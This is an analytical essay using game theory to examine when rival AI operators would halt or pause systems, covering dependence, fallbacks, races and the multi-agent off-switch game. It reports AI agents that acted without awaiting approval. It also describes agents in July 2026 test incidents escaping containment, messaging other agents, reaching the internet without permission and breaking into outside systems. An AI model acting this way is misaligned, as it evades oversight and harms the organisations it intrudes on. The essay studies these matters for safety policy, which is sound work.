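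In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) predict that when firms in a declining industry have the same costs per unit but different market shares, the largest firm leaves first. Suppose a shrinking market could support the large firm alone for another five years, or the small firm alone, which needs fewer customers, for another ten. If both were still open shortly before the five years were up, the small firm would hold on, because the large one would soon have to close anyway. Knowing this, the large firm would gain nothing by waiting until then, so it would close a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the day when competing starts to lose money. The large firm therefore closes on that day, without a war of attrition.

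A large firm can outlast a small one if its scale makes production cheap enough, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples suggest that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly big. Their 1990 paper, *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, models firms that can cut capacity gradually instead of closing completely. In that model, large firms shrink to the size of their smaller rivals before the small ones cut anything.

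The evidence from real industries is mixed. Lieberman's *Exit from Declining Industries* (1990) studied 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small and that small plants closed more often. Among plants of the same size, however, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. Cost advantages may explain why size protected many firms, while the higher closure rate among large firms' plants fits Ghemawat and Nalebuff's argument.

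Rising danger can have the same effect on AI operators as falling demand. Suppose two operators in a game of chicken have private stakes of 6 and 9. The harm from one running system, H1, starts at 2 and rises by 1 each month, and a second system always adds another 12. H1 reaches 6 at four months. Beyond that point, the operator with the smaller stake would switch off even if its rival had already done so. The other operator would not reach its own such point until seven months. If both know this, the operator with the smaller stake cannot expect to outlast the other and should stop at the beginning.

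In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The firm ahead races until its AI is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The most capable AI determines the risk in this model, so only the leader can reduce it by pausing.

None of these results implies that the safer system will be the one left running. An operator can outlast its rival because it values its system more or because it underestimates the danger. If two operators have the same stake and one thinks H1 is half as large as the other does, the more worried operator will stop first. If the more worried operator was right, the one that underestimated the danger will still be running its system.

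## Two countries' cyber-defence systems: how dependence changes the game

The private stake that decides who gives way can grow while a system runs, because its users gradually lose the ability to do without it. National cyber-defence is a plausible case. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study whether two AI systems that would each accept human control when alone still accept it when both are present. An early version of their paper, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, illustrates this with the example of two nations that use AI against cyber threats.

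Each system can act at once, wait for a human to approve or forbid the action, or switch itself off. These are the example's payoffs for waiting and acting:

| Payoff to one nation | Other system waits | Other system acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 2 |
| Act | 4 | 3 |

This part of the game is an assurance game, and waiting is better on average if the other system is more than one-third likely to wait. Switching off is a poor choice, because a system that is off while the other waits gets 0 and the other gets 5.

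### When two obedient systems stop waiting

The example only illustrates the formal model, which builds on a 2017 off-switch game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that game, a single AI system doesn't know how much a human would value its action. If it waits, the human can forbid a harmful action but sometimes makes mistakes. The system therefore waits only if it is unsure enough whether the action is good. With the settings in Agrawal and colleagues' examples, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking above that range and switches itself off below it.

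Two systems each expect their own action to be worth 0.4, and each would wait if it were alone. If the effects of the two actions simply add up, each still waits whatever the other does, and the same proof covers any number of systems. But if acting together brings an extra 0.15, a system that expects the other to act values its own action at 0.55 and acts without asking. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a small departure from it can break the result. Likewise, if the harms in the shutdown payoffs simply add up, an operator's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does.

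The published version replaces the two nations with two advertising campaigns that share a budget. Each AI agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If an agent waits, the human manager can choose to run only the other campaign. Because of this, one agent prefers to launch without asking, whatever the other does. The second agent would wait if the first did, but it can work out that the first will launch, so it launches too. By their own estimates, they get −0.10 and 0.10, but would have got 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

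The model fits rival nations less well than it fits two advertising agents, because it has one human overseer for both systems and gives everyone the same payoff, though the systems may have different expectations. Agrawal and colleagues think that several overseers would probably make matters worse. An earlier model, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), does include an attacking and a defending system, but it also has only one overseer. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the systems choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. A system that moved first might be able to show that it was willing to wait.

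In all of these models the AI makes the choice, but its operator must separately decide whether to halt it. A system that waits for approval is still running, and the operator can approve everything it proposes. Obedience makes a halt possible but doesn't make it likely, so two governments with perfectly obedient systems can still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A government might even decide in advance to let its system act without approval, because a human would take minutes to answer an attack that lasts seconds.

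Systems that sometimes disobey shutdown orders would make the governments' promises less reliable. In the first section's assurance game, an operator needs to be 67 percent sure that its rival's system will be off. If that system obeys only 90 percent of the time, the operator needs to be 74 percent sure that the rival government will give the order.

### Pausing development and halting a running system

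In a pause, both countries would slow the training of new AIs but keep running the ones people use now, so they would give up future gains but not present services. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument, the supporter of a pause makes this point to an opponent who may be worried about losing existing chatbots. A halt also takes away present services, including any that people can no longer replace, but it ends the danger from the running system, which a pause may not.

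*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines state risk as danger that depends on the level of technology already reached, and transition risk as danger that comes from advancing it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* and gives "step risk" as another name for transition risk.

State risk, the risk from keeping existing systems in use, builds up with time. If those systems carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a ten-year pause in development leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If each new generation of AI carries a 5 percent chance and one arrives every year, switching off the systems in use while development continues leaves a 40 percent chance over the same ten years. Doing neither leaves 51 percent. A government that agrees to only one of these measures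 therefore still faces the danger that the other would remove.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mostly sceptical of slowing technology. If all the danger is state risk and that risk never falls, halting technology for ever makes a catastrophe certain. Faster progress can then be safer in the long run, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. If each advance carries its own risk however quickly it comes, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones, speed makes no difference and only stopping reduces the risk. In a later version (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

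This objection to pausing AI is weaker than it looks, because the basic result assumes that safety technology speeds up and slows down with everything else. A pause could stop stronger AI while safety research continues, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is based on state risk. The result is no objection to a halt, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat bans on using a risky technology as a separate choice from the speed of development, and say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating use.

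For an operator deciding whether to switch off, H1 and H2 should include only the harm that switching off would remove. In Gan's baseline scenario, half the danger comes from training and half from use. If half the harm in the assurance game came from development that would go on anyway, H1 and H2 would fall from 8 and 10 to 4 and 5. With a private stake of 6, running would then be dominant, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The same correction would also turn the chicken example into a prisoner's dilemma.

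### What dependence does to the payoffs

The value of running the system, v, is how much better off a country is with it on than with it off. So v rises when having the system off becomes worse, even if the system doesn't improve.

Suppose a country's cyber-defences are worth 12 with AI. While the country still employs enough analysts to defend its networks by other means, the defences are worth 8 without AI, so v is 4. Some years later, many of the analysts have left and nobody has trained replacements. The defences are worth 5 without AI, so v is 7. Eventually the defences are worth 1 without AI, and v is 11.

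The next table applies this to two equally dependent countries. As in the assurance and chicken examples, the harm from two running systems (H2) is 10 and the advantage that passes to a rival (a) is 2. Payoffs here are relative to having no defences at all, rather than to both systems being off.

| Worth of defences without AI | v | Both off | Both running | Game if H1 = 8 | Game if H1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
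| 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | Assurance game | Chicken |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Deadlock | Deadlock |

In both examples, running becomes dominant once v passes 6, and mutual running becomes the preferred outcome once v passes 10. Between those values, each extra unit of dependence adds one to the penalty needed to stop an operator from restarting and subtracts one from the value of a mutual shutdown to that operator. The game with harms of 8 and 16, in which stopping was dominant, becomes a prisoner's dilemma when v is 7.

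At v = 11, the two countries have nothing to enforce, because both would rather keep their AI running. Running still brings each of them 2, as it did when they could both have stopped and had 8 each. If an observer asked the two governments at this point what they wanted, they would say that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger, and on their payoffs that would be true.

Cyber-defence may be especially prone to this because criminals and other states would keep attacking after a mutual shutdown. Losing the analysts would therefore hurt even if both sides kept the agreement perfectly.

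### When only one country depends on its system

In the first section's example, where the operator's v is 7, the rival's v is 4 and the harms are those of the assurance game, both countries keep their systems running. The rival does so only because being off alone would give it −10 instead of −6. As the less dependent country, it could accept a shutdown only if the operator shut down too.

The less dependent country could, however, pay the dependent one to shut down too. A mutual shutdown would raise the less dependent country's payoff from −6 to 0, while the dependent country gains only 1 by running its system alone. Any payment between 1 and 6, made only while the dependent country's system stays off, would leave both better off than they are with both systems running. The payment could be money or help with training analysts. If the dependent country's v were 11, the payment would have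 to be between 5 and 6, and if v were above 12, no payment would work.

In chicken, with H1 at 2, the dependent country still runs its system whatever its rival does, but the rival now does better to stop (−4 against −6). The independent rival therefore stops and bears the loss. On the table's scale, the dependent country gets 12 and its rival gets 4, whereas two independent countries choosing at random would average 5.3 each. Dependence gives a country the same advantage as the discarded steering wheel, so its government may be in no hurry to end it. If both governments reason this way and become dependent, both systems run and each country gets 2.

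### How long it takes to remove a system

The best recent evidence on removing AI concerns companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation of American businesses that run Chinese AI models. Their press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairs warn that if the models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

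That forecast rests largely on an analogy with telephone equipment. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs recall that a House committee warned about the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing AI models adapted from Chinese ones would take months, according to the foreword.

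The companies' own figures are even less alarming. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told investigators that it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

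But DoorDash's six-month estimate was for replacing one AI model with another. A halt that covered all comparable systems would remove the substitutes too. Airbnb, for example, uses a Chinese model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. It could presumably switch to an American model, but if people had to write the summaries, at five minutes each, it would need about 2,600 of them working full time. Six months is therefore a fair guide to dependence on a particular model, but probably much too low for dependence on AI.

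Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how dependent a company or country is. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing because anyone can download the models, so spending figures reveal little. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. The original developer also cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded. Each company that runs the model is a separate operator with its own v.

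The time it takes to install a substitute also affects how long a halt should last. If v is 11 for the first six months and 4 after that, payoffs are monthly averages, and the harms are those of the assurance game, then a six-month halt is deadlock. Over a year, v averages 7.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Over two years, v averages 5.75 and it is an assurance game again, though each side would need to be 96 percent sure that the other would halt. This assumes that both sides are bound for the whole period, since in the early months each would prefer that both restart. Six months' notice would avoid the problem by letting both install substitutes first, but an emergency may leave no time for it.

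### Whether fallback systems could reverse the shift

A fallback is another way of doing the work, such as trained staff or older software, that an operator keeps ready in case it has to switch off its AI. In the assurance example, the fallback can be worse than the AI as long as it keeps the defences worth more than 6, so that v stays below 6. A better fallback also reduces the trust each side needs. An operator must be 83 percent sure that its rival will stop if the defences are worth 7 without AI, but only 33 percent sure if they are worth 10.

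Preparing to stop also takes less trust than stopping. Suppose each country's defences are worth 5 without AI, and a fallback that raises this to 8 costs 1. If both countries build one and then stop, each gets 7. If only one country builds a fallback, it will end up running its AI anyway and get 1, instead of the 2 it would get by not building. Building is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other side also builds and stops is more than one in six. A government that trusts its rival far too little to switch off its AI could still have good reason to keep training analysts.

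The fallback has to keep working during the halt. A second AI system is no help if it turns out to share a base model with the first, a problem Cursor's customers could have faced. Staff who never do the work by hand will also get worse at it, so a country would have to practise running without AI and accept weaker defences during each exercise.

In chicken, a fallback mostly benefits the other side. If H1 is 2 and only one country builds a fallback, that country can stop its system while its dependent rival keeps running. Its payoff, after the cost of the fallback, rises from 2 to 3, while the rival's rises from 2 to 12. Each country would therefore prefer that the other keep its analysts, and both may put off hiring them.

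## The Leuven moratorium model: leaders and laggards

Rivals can differ in how capable their AI is, as well as in how much they depend on it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, study two states of unequal ability that could each develop superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium say that each state gains by racing whatever the other does, but Roussel and colleagues argue that this is true only while states think losing control of superintelligence would do fairly little harm compared with the benefit of winning.

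### The four thresholds

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses carries on toward superintelligence but takes every precaution, so one of the two still wins in the end. A state that races skips some precautions, which speeds it up but creates a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
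- σ, technological uncertainty, which determines how often the laggard wins by luck
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W)
- C, the cost of losing control, which both states bear and which is measured against a safe win
- s, the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, the gap Δ shifts by 0.15 in that state's favour, because each unit of safety given up in the model adds one unit of speed.

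Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. Each state then has two thresholds, which makes four in all:

- It pauses alongside a rival that pauses if C > W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1.
- It pauses even against a rival that races if C > sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, these simplify to 5.18L − 1 and 19.73L − 1.

| Gap | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses regardless |
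|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C > 1.6 | C > 8.9 | C > 1.6 | C > 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C > 0.4 | C > 4.3 | C > 2.8 | C > 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always | C > 1.4 | C > 3.6 | C > 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, mutual racing is the only equilibrium, either because both states are in a prisoner's dilemma or because racing is one state's dominant strategy and the other follows. Trust is an assurance game. In Subversion, the leader's dominant strategy is to pause and the laggard's is to race. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

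| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The game is never chicken for any positive C. If two states are equally matched and only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time, which creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If the other state races too, that chance rises only to 15 percent. The first racer therefore creates most of the risk, and the same condition favours an assurance game over chicken in the shutdown payoffs.

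### What a lead changes

Two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C passes 1.6, but just above that level each needs a lot of trust in the other. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. This threshold falls to 48 percent at C = 3 and 20 percent at C = 5, and above C = 8.9 a state needs no trust.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. These are the payoffs when C is 2, with the leader's first:

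| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better to pause and the laggard does better to race. The laggard prefers to race partly because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader therefore pauses while the laggard races. Even so, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

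The laggard joins the pause only when C passes 3.6. A lead therefore raises the value of C at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 3.6. Above 3.6, though, the lead removes the trust problem, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause anyway. By contrast, two equal states at C = 4 could still race out of mistrust.

The trust problem disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, just under the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. If the gap is smaller, a laggard that races will probably overtake a leader that pauses. W doesn't change this cut-off, but it does affect how bad a loss of control must be before anyone pauses. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins the race.

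In Subversion, the leader could compensate the laggard for stopping, because at C = 2 the laggard's racing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.37 and raises the laggard's by only 0.09. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain of this kind, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but its success depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

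### How much rests on the assumptions

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the risk from advanced AI in general, not the difference in risk between racing and pausing. The assumption that a pause removes all the danger is also generous, but it matters less than one might expect. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15 to 5 percent, the thresholds for equal states would be 2.0 and 6.3 instead of 1.6 and 8.9.

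The assumption that a paused state keeps working matters more. Suppose instead that a moratorium froze all work on superintelligence, that the freeze was worth 0.5 to each state, and that a state breaking it alone was certain to win. Breaking it alone would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each state would be willing to keep the moratorium if the other did once C passed 2.3, whatever the gap between them. But each would also race if the other did, because a frozen leader would be sure to lose, so a lead would no longer remove the need for trust.

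States act on the C they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence about the thresholds, since none of it compares the loss with the prize. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model, Roussel and colleagues say that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth it. A commenter on the essay objected that China is mostly trying to spread cheap AI through its industry, not racing to superintelligence. If so, American planners who use the model would treat China as a determined laggard when it might accept a pause at a much lower C.

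### Whether the laggard should stop first

In the Leuven model, the laggard is the last to stop. There is also a case for the laggard to stop first, in the hope that the leader will use the extra time to be careful. It rests on four conditions:

- At current speeds, the laggard cannot overtake the leader.
- The leader will not slow down enough on its own to let the laggard overtake it.
- The laggard would rather survive under a victorious leader than see an AI take control from everyone.
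- The first superintelligence decides everything, so coming second is worth nothing extra.

If all four hold, the laggard gains nothing by racing. Even a small chance of a safer defeat is an improvement, so the laggard has reason to pause even if it thinks the danger is small and the leader is unlikely to slow down. The leader should then pause too, as long as it would see the laggard restart, could stay ahead if both resumed, and expects no new method to let the laggard overtake it during the pause.

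The two arguments differ partly on the laggard's chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that luck always plays some part, so the laggard gives up a real chance if it stops. But when the gap is 0.5 and the leader is paused, racing at C = 2 improves the laggard's expected payoff by less than 0.01. If the leader were racing, perhaps because it underestimated the danger, the laggard should stop if it saw more than a 1 percent chance that the leader would follow. With a gap of 0.2, that chance would have to be more than 17 percent for stopping to make sense.

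They also disagree about whether the leader will respond. In the Leuven model, both states choose at once. Suppose instead that the laggard moves first and the leader sees its choice, with a gap of 0.2 and C at 1. The leader then prefers to pause if the laggard has paused (0.88 against 0.68) and to race if the laggard is racing (0.60 against 0.57). The laggard therefore gets 0.12 by pausing and −0.05 by racing, so it should pause, even though racing is dominant for it when both choose at once.

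Once C passes 1.4, the leader will pause even if the laggard races, so the laggard no longer has this reason to stop. A leader known to be very cautious can therefore make its rival less cautious. The leader might do better to promise to pause only while the laggard does, but at this level of C it would not want to carry out its threat to resume racing.

The case for stopping first has practical weaknesses too. A laggard can rarely be sure that it has no chance of winning, as DeepSeek's unexpectedly strong model showed in 2025. A short pause may not make superintelligence much safer. If there are several laggards, all may have to stop before the leader feels secure. A leader could speed up to make its rival's position more hopeless, but that would increase the danger if the rival kept racing.

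### Earlier models of gaps and information

Earlier researchers studied how careful each side would be, rather than whether it would pause altogether. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build a powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't care who wins.

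In the older model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 percent. The leader in the Leuven model can be far more careful with the same lead. One reason is that its rival can gain only 0.15 by cutting corners, whereas a team in the older model can gain up to 1 by abandoning every precaution.

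Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Take two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and the winner of a two-team race is reckless only if both teams have low capability. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60 percent if they know no team's capability, not even their own, and 67 percent if they know only their own or everyone's.

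Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model and partly reversed the result. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the main example, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when "decisiveness" is above 6. Decisiveness is the inverse of the Leuven model's σ, so σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to 10 and 5. Whether states should reveal their progress may therefore depend on how predictable AI research is.

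Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases, though these do not test the model. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the gap was narrow, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. By contrast, Soviet leaders only boasted about their long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile case is better evidence about false beliefs than about gaps, since the supposed laggard was ahead.

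A laggard's behaviour may also depend on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back until it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on the risky version. In that case, the shared danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without taking so much risk. In the Leuven model, by contrast, a racing laggard that closes the gap can draw a paused leader back into the race.

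Experimental evidence on laggards is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step or a faster, better-paid one that increased the player's own risk of a setback. People chose the unsafe step more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. Their opponent's last move predicted their choice more strongly. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent.

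These results come from exploratory analysis, after the experiment failed to support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who fall behind would endanger their rivals as readily.

### Unequal operators of running systems

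In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing a technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops developing ends the danger and keeps its income. If an operator instead loses income worth a tenth of a safe win by switching off a running system, adding that loss to the Leuven model raises the thresholds for stopping. With a gap of 0.2, the leader stops regardless of what the laggard does only when C is above 2.4, up from 1.4, and the laggard joins only when C is above 5.3, up from 3.6.

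The case for the laggard to stop first mostly fails for systems already in use, because its fourth condition rarely holds. The second-best chatbot or translation service still brings in money every day. The argument fits better where only the best system is useful, which might be true of some military systems.

In the Leuven model, both systems can cause harm if both are running, whereas most race models count only harm from the winner's system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's precautions also matter, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. When states know nobody's capability, including their own, and enmity is 0.9, each is only 55 percent as careful if both sides' precautions count equally as it is if only the winner's count.

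In the shutdown payoffs, capability can affect both what a system is worth and how much harm it does. In the prisoner's dilemma with v at 4, each system adds a harm of 3, and a penalty of more than 3 is enough to keep either system off. In an unequal version, the leader's system is worth 7 and adds a harm of 4, while the laggard's is worth 1 and adds a harm of 2. The advantage *a* stays at 2. A penalty of just over 1 is now enough to keep the laggard's system off, but the leader's requires more than 5. The laggard cannot deter the leader by threatening to restart, because the leader gets 1 when both run and 0 when both are off. The leader can still deter the laggard with the same threat, because the laggard gets −5 when both run.

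An assurance game can break down in several ways. The next table keeps each operator's private stake at 6 and varies only the harm.

| Leader's system alone | Laggard's system alone | Both systems | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10 | Matches | Matches | Both off or both running |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | Matches | Always runs | Both running |
| 10 | 3 | 11 | Always stops | Always runs | Only the laggard running |
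| 12 | 7 | 14 | Always stops | Matches | Both off |

In the second row, the laggard's system isn't dangerous enough for its operator to want to switch it off, and the leader restarts its own because its rival is running. In the third row, the leader's system is so dangerous that its operator stops anyway. In the last row, the laggard's system is also dangerous enough to switch off, so both operators stop without needing trust or a penalty. As in the Leuven model, inequality can rule out a joint halt at one level of danger and guarantee it at a higher one.

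In chicken, inequality between the rivals can determine which one stops. Suppose the leader's system causes a harm of 5 if it runs alone, the laggard's causes 1, and the two together cause 10, with each operator's private stake still at 6. The laggard always runs its system, because doing so never adds more than 5 to the harm, which is less than its stake. The leader would then add 9 by running too, so it stops, and only the less dangerous system stays on. But a more capable system is probably also worth more to its operator. If the leader's stake is 10, the leader always runs its system as well. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because both systems stay on though both operators would prefer them off.

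## The containment failures of July 2026: private warnings and joint shutdown

In the games so far, both operators have mostly known how much harm their systems could do. Real operators estimate it from their own tests and records, which their rivals cannot read. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped security tests and got into outside organisations' computers. Neither company had acted on the first signs of this in its own records.

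### When each company knew

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability, and the most active was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks later, traced the warning signs back to late May, when one of the company's teams saw an agent post messages for other agents and reach the internet without permission.

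The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. They fixed the security faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The next day, its staff linked their models to a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

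In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
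|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agent at OpenAI reaches the internet | One OpenAI team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent | Everyone, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's announcement | Everyone |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds its three incidents | Anthropic |
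| 30 July | Anthropic's announcement | Everyone |

After finding the incidents, Anthropic still had to decide how alarming they were. OpenAI's agents had forced their way out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away signs that their targets were real.

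### What they stopped and what rivals could see

OpenAI deactivated the research model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks that involved running code or reaching the internet, until it had checked each kind of task. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

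The companies therefore halted some systems running internally and paused some development. Neither reported switching off a product that customers were using, which would probably have been a much larger sacrifice.

Rivals had to rely largely on what the companies chose to announce. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI would not say when it would publish them. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its training pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. A rival relying on the Axios report could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still training as usual.

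Companies also have a competitive reason to keep evidence private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

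Withheld evidence can change an outsider's view of the danger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's internal report on behalf of METR. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe from its models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A rival with only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring.

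### How private estimates change the assurance game

Each company had its own imperfect estimate of the danger and had to guess what its rival had seen and would do. Game theorists study this kind of situation as a global game, a concept Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, the players do not know the exact payoffs. Each receives a private estimate and knows that the other's may differ slightly.

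In the shutdown case, with v still at 4 and a at 2, the private stake k is 6. Let H be the harm when both systems run, and suppose one system alone causes 80 percent of it, so H1 is 0.8H and H2 is H. If the rival is off, stopping prevents 0.8H of harm, so it is better when 0.8H is greater than 6, or H is above 7.5. If the rival is running, stopping prevents only the extra 0.2H, so it is better only when 0.2H is greater than 6, or H is above 30.

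| Harm when both run (H) | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Deadlock |
| 4 to 7.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.5 to 30 | Assurance game |
| Above 30 | Stopping is dominant |

In the first section's assurance game, H is 10. If both operators know the exact value of H, and each knows that the other knows it, the game has two equilibria, one in which both switch off and one in which both keep running. The theory for that case cannot predict which will occur.

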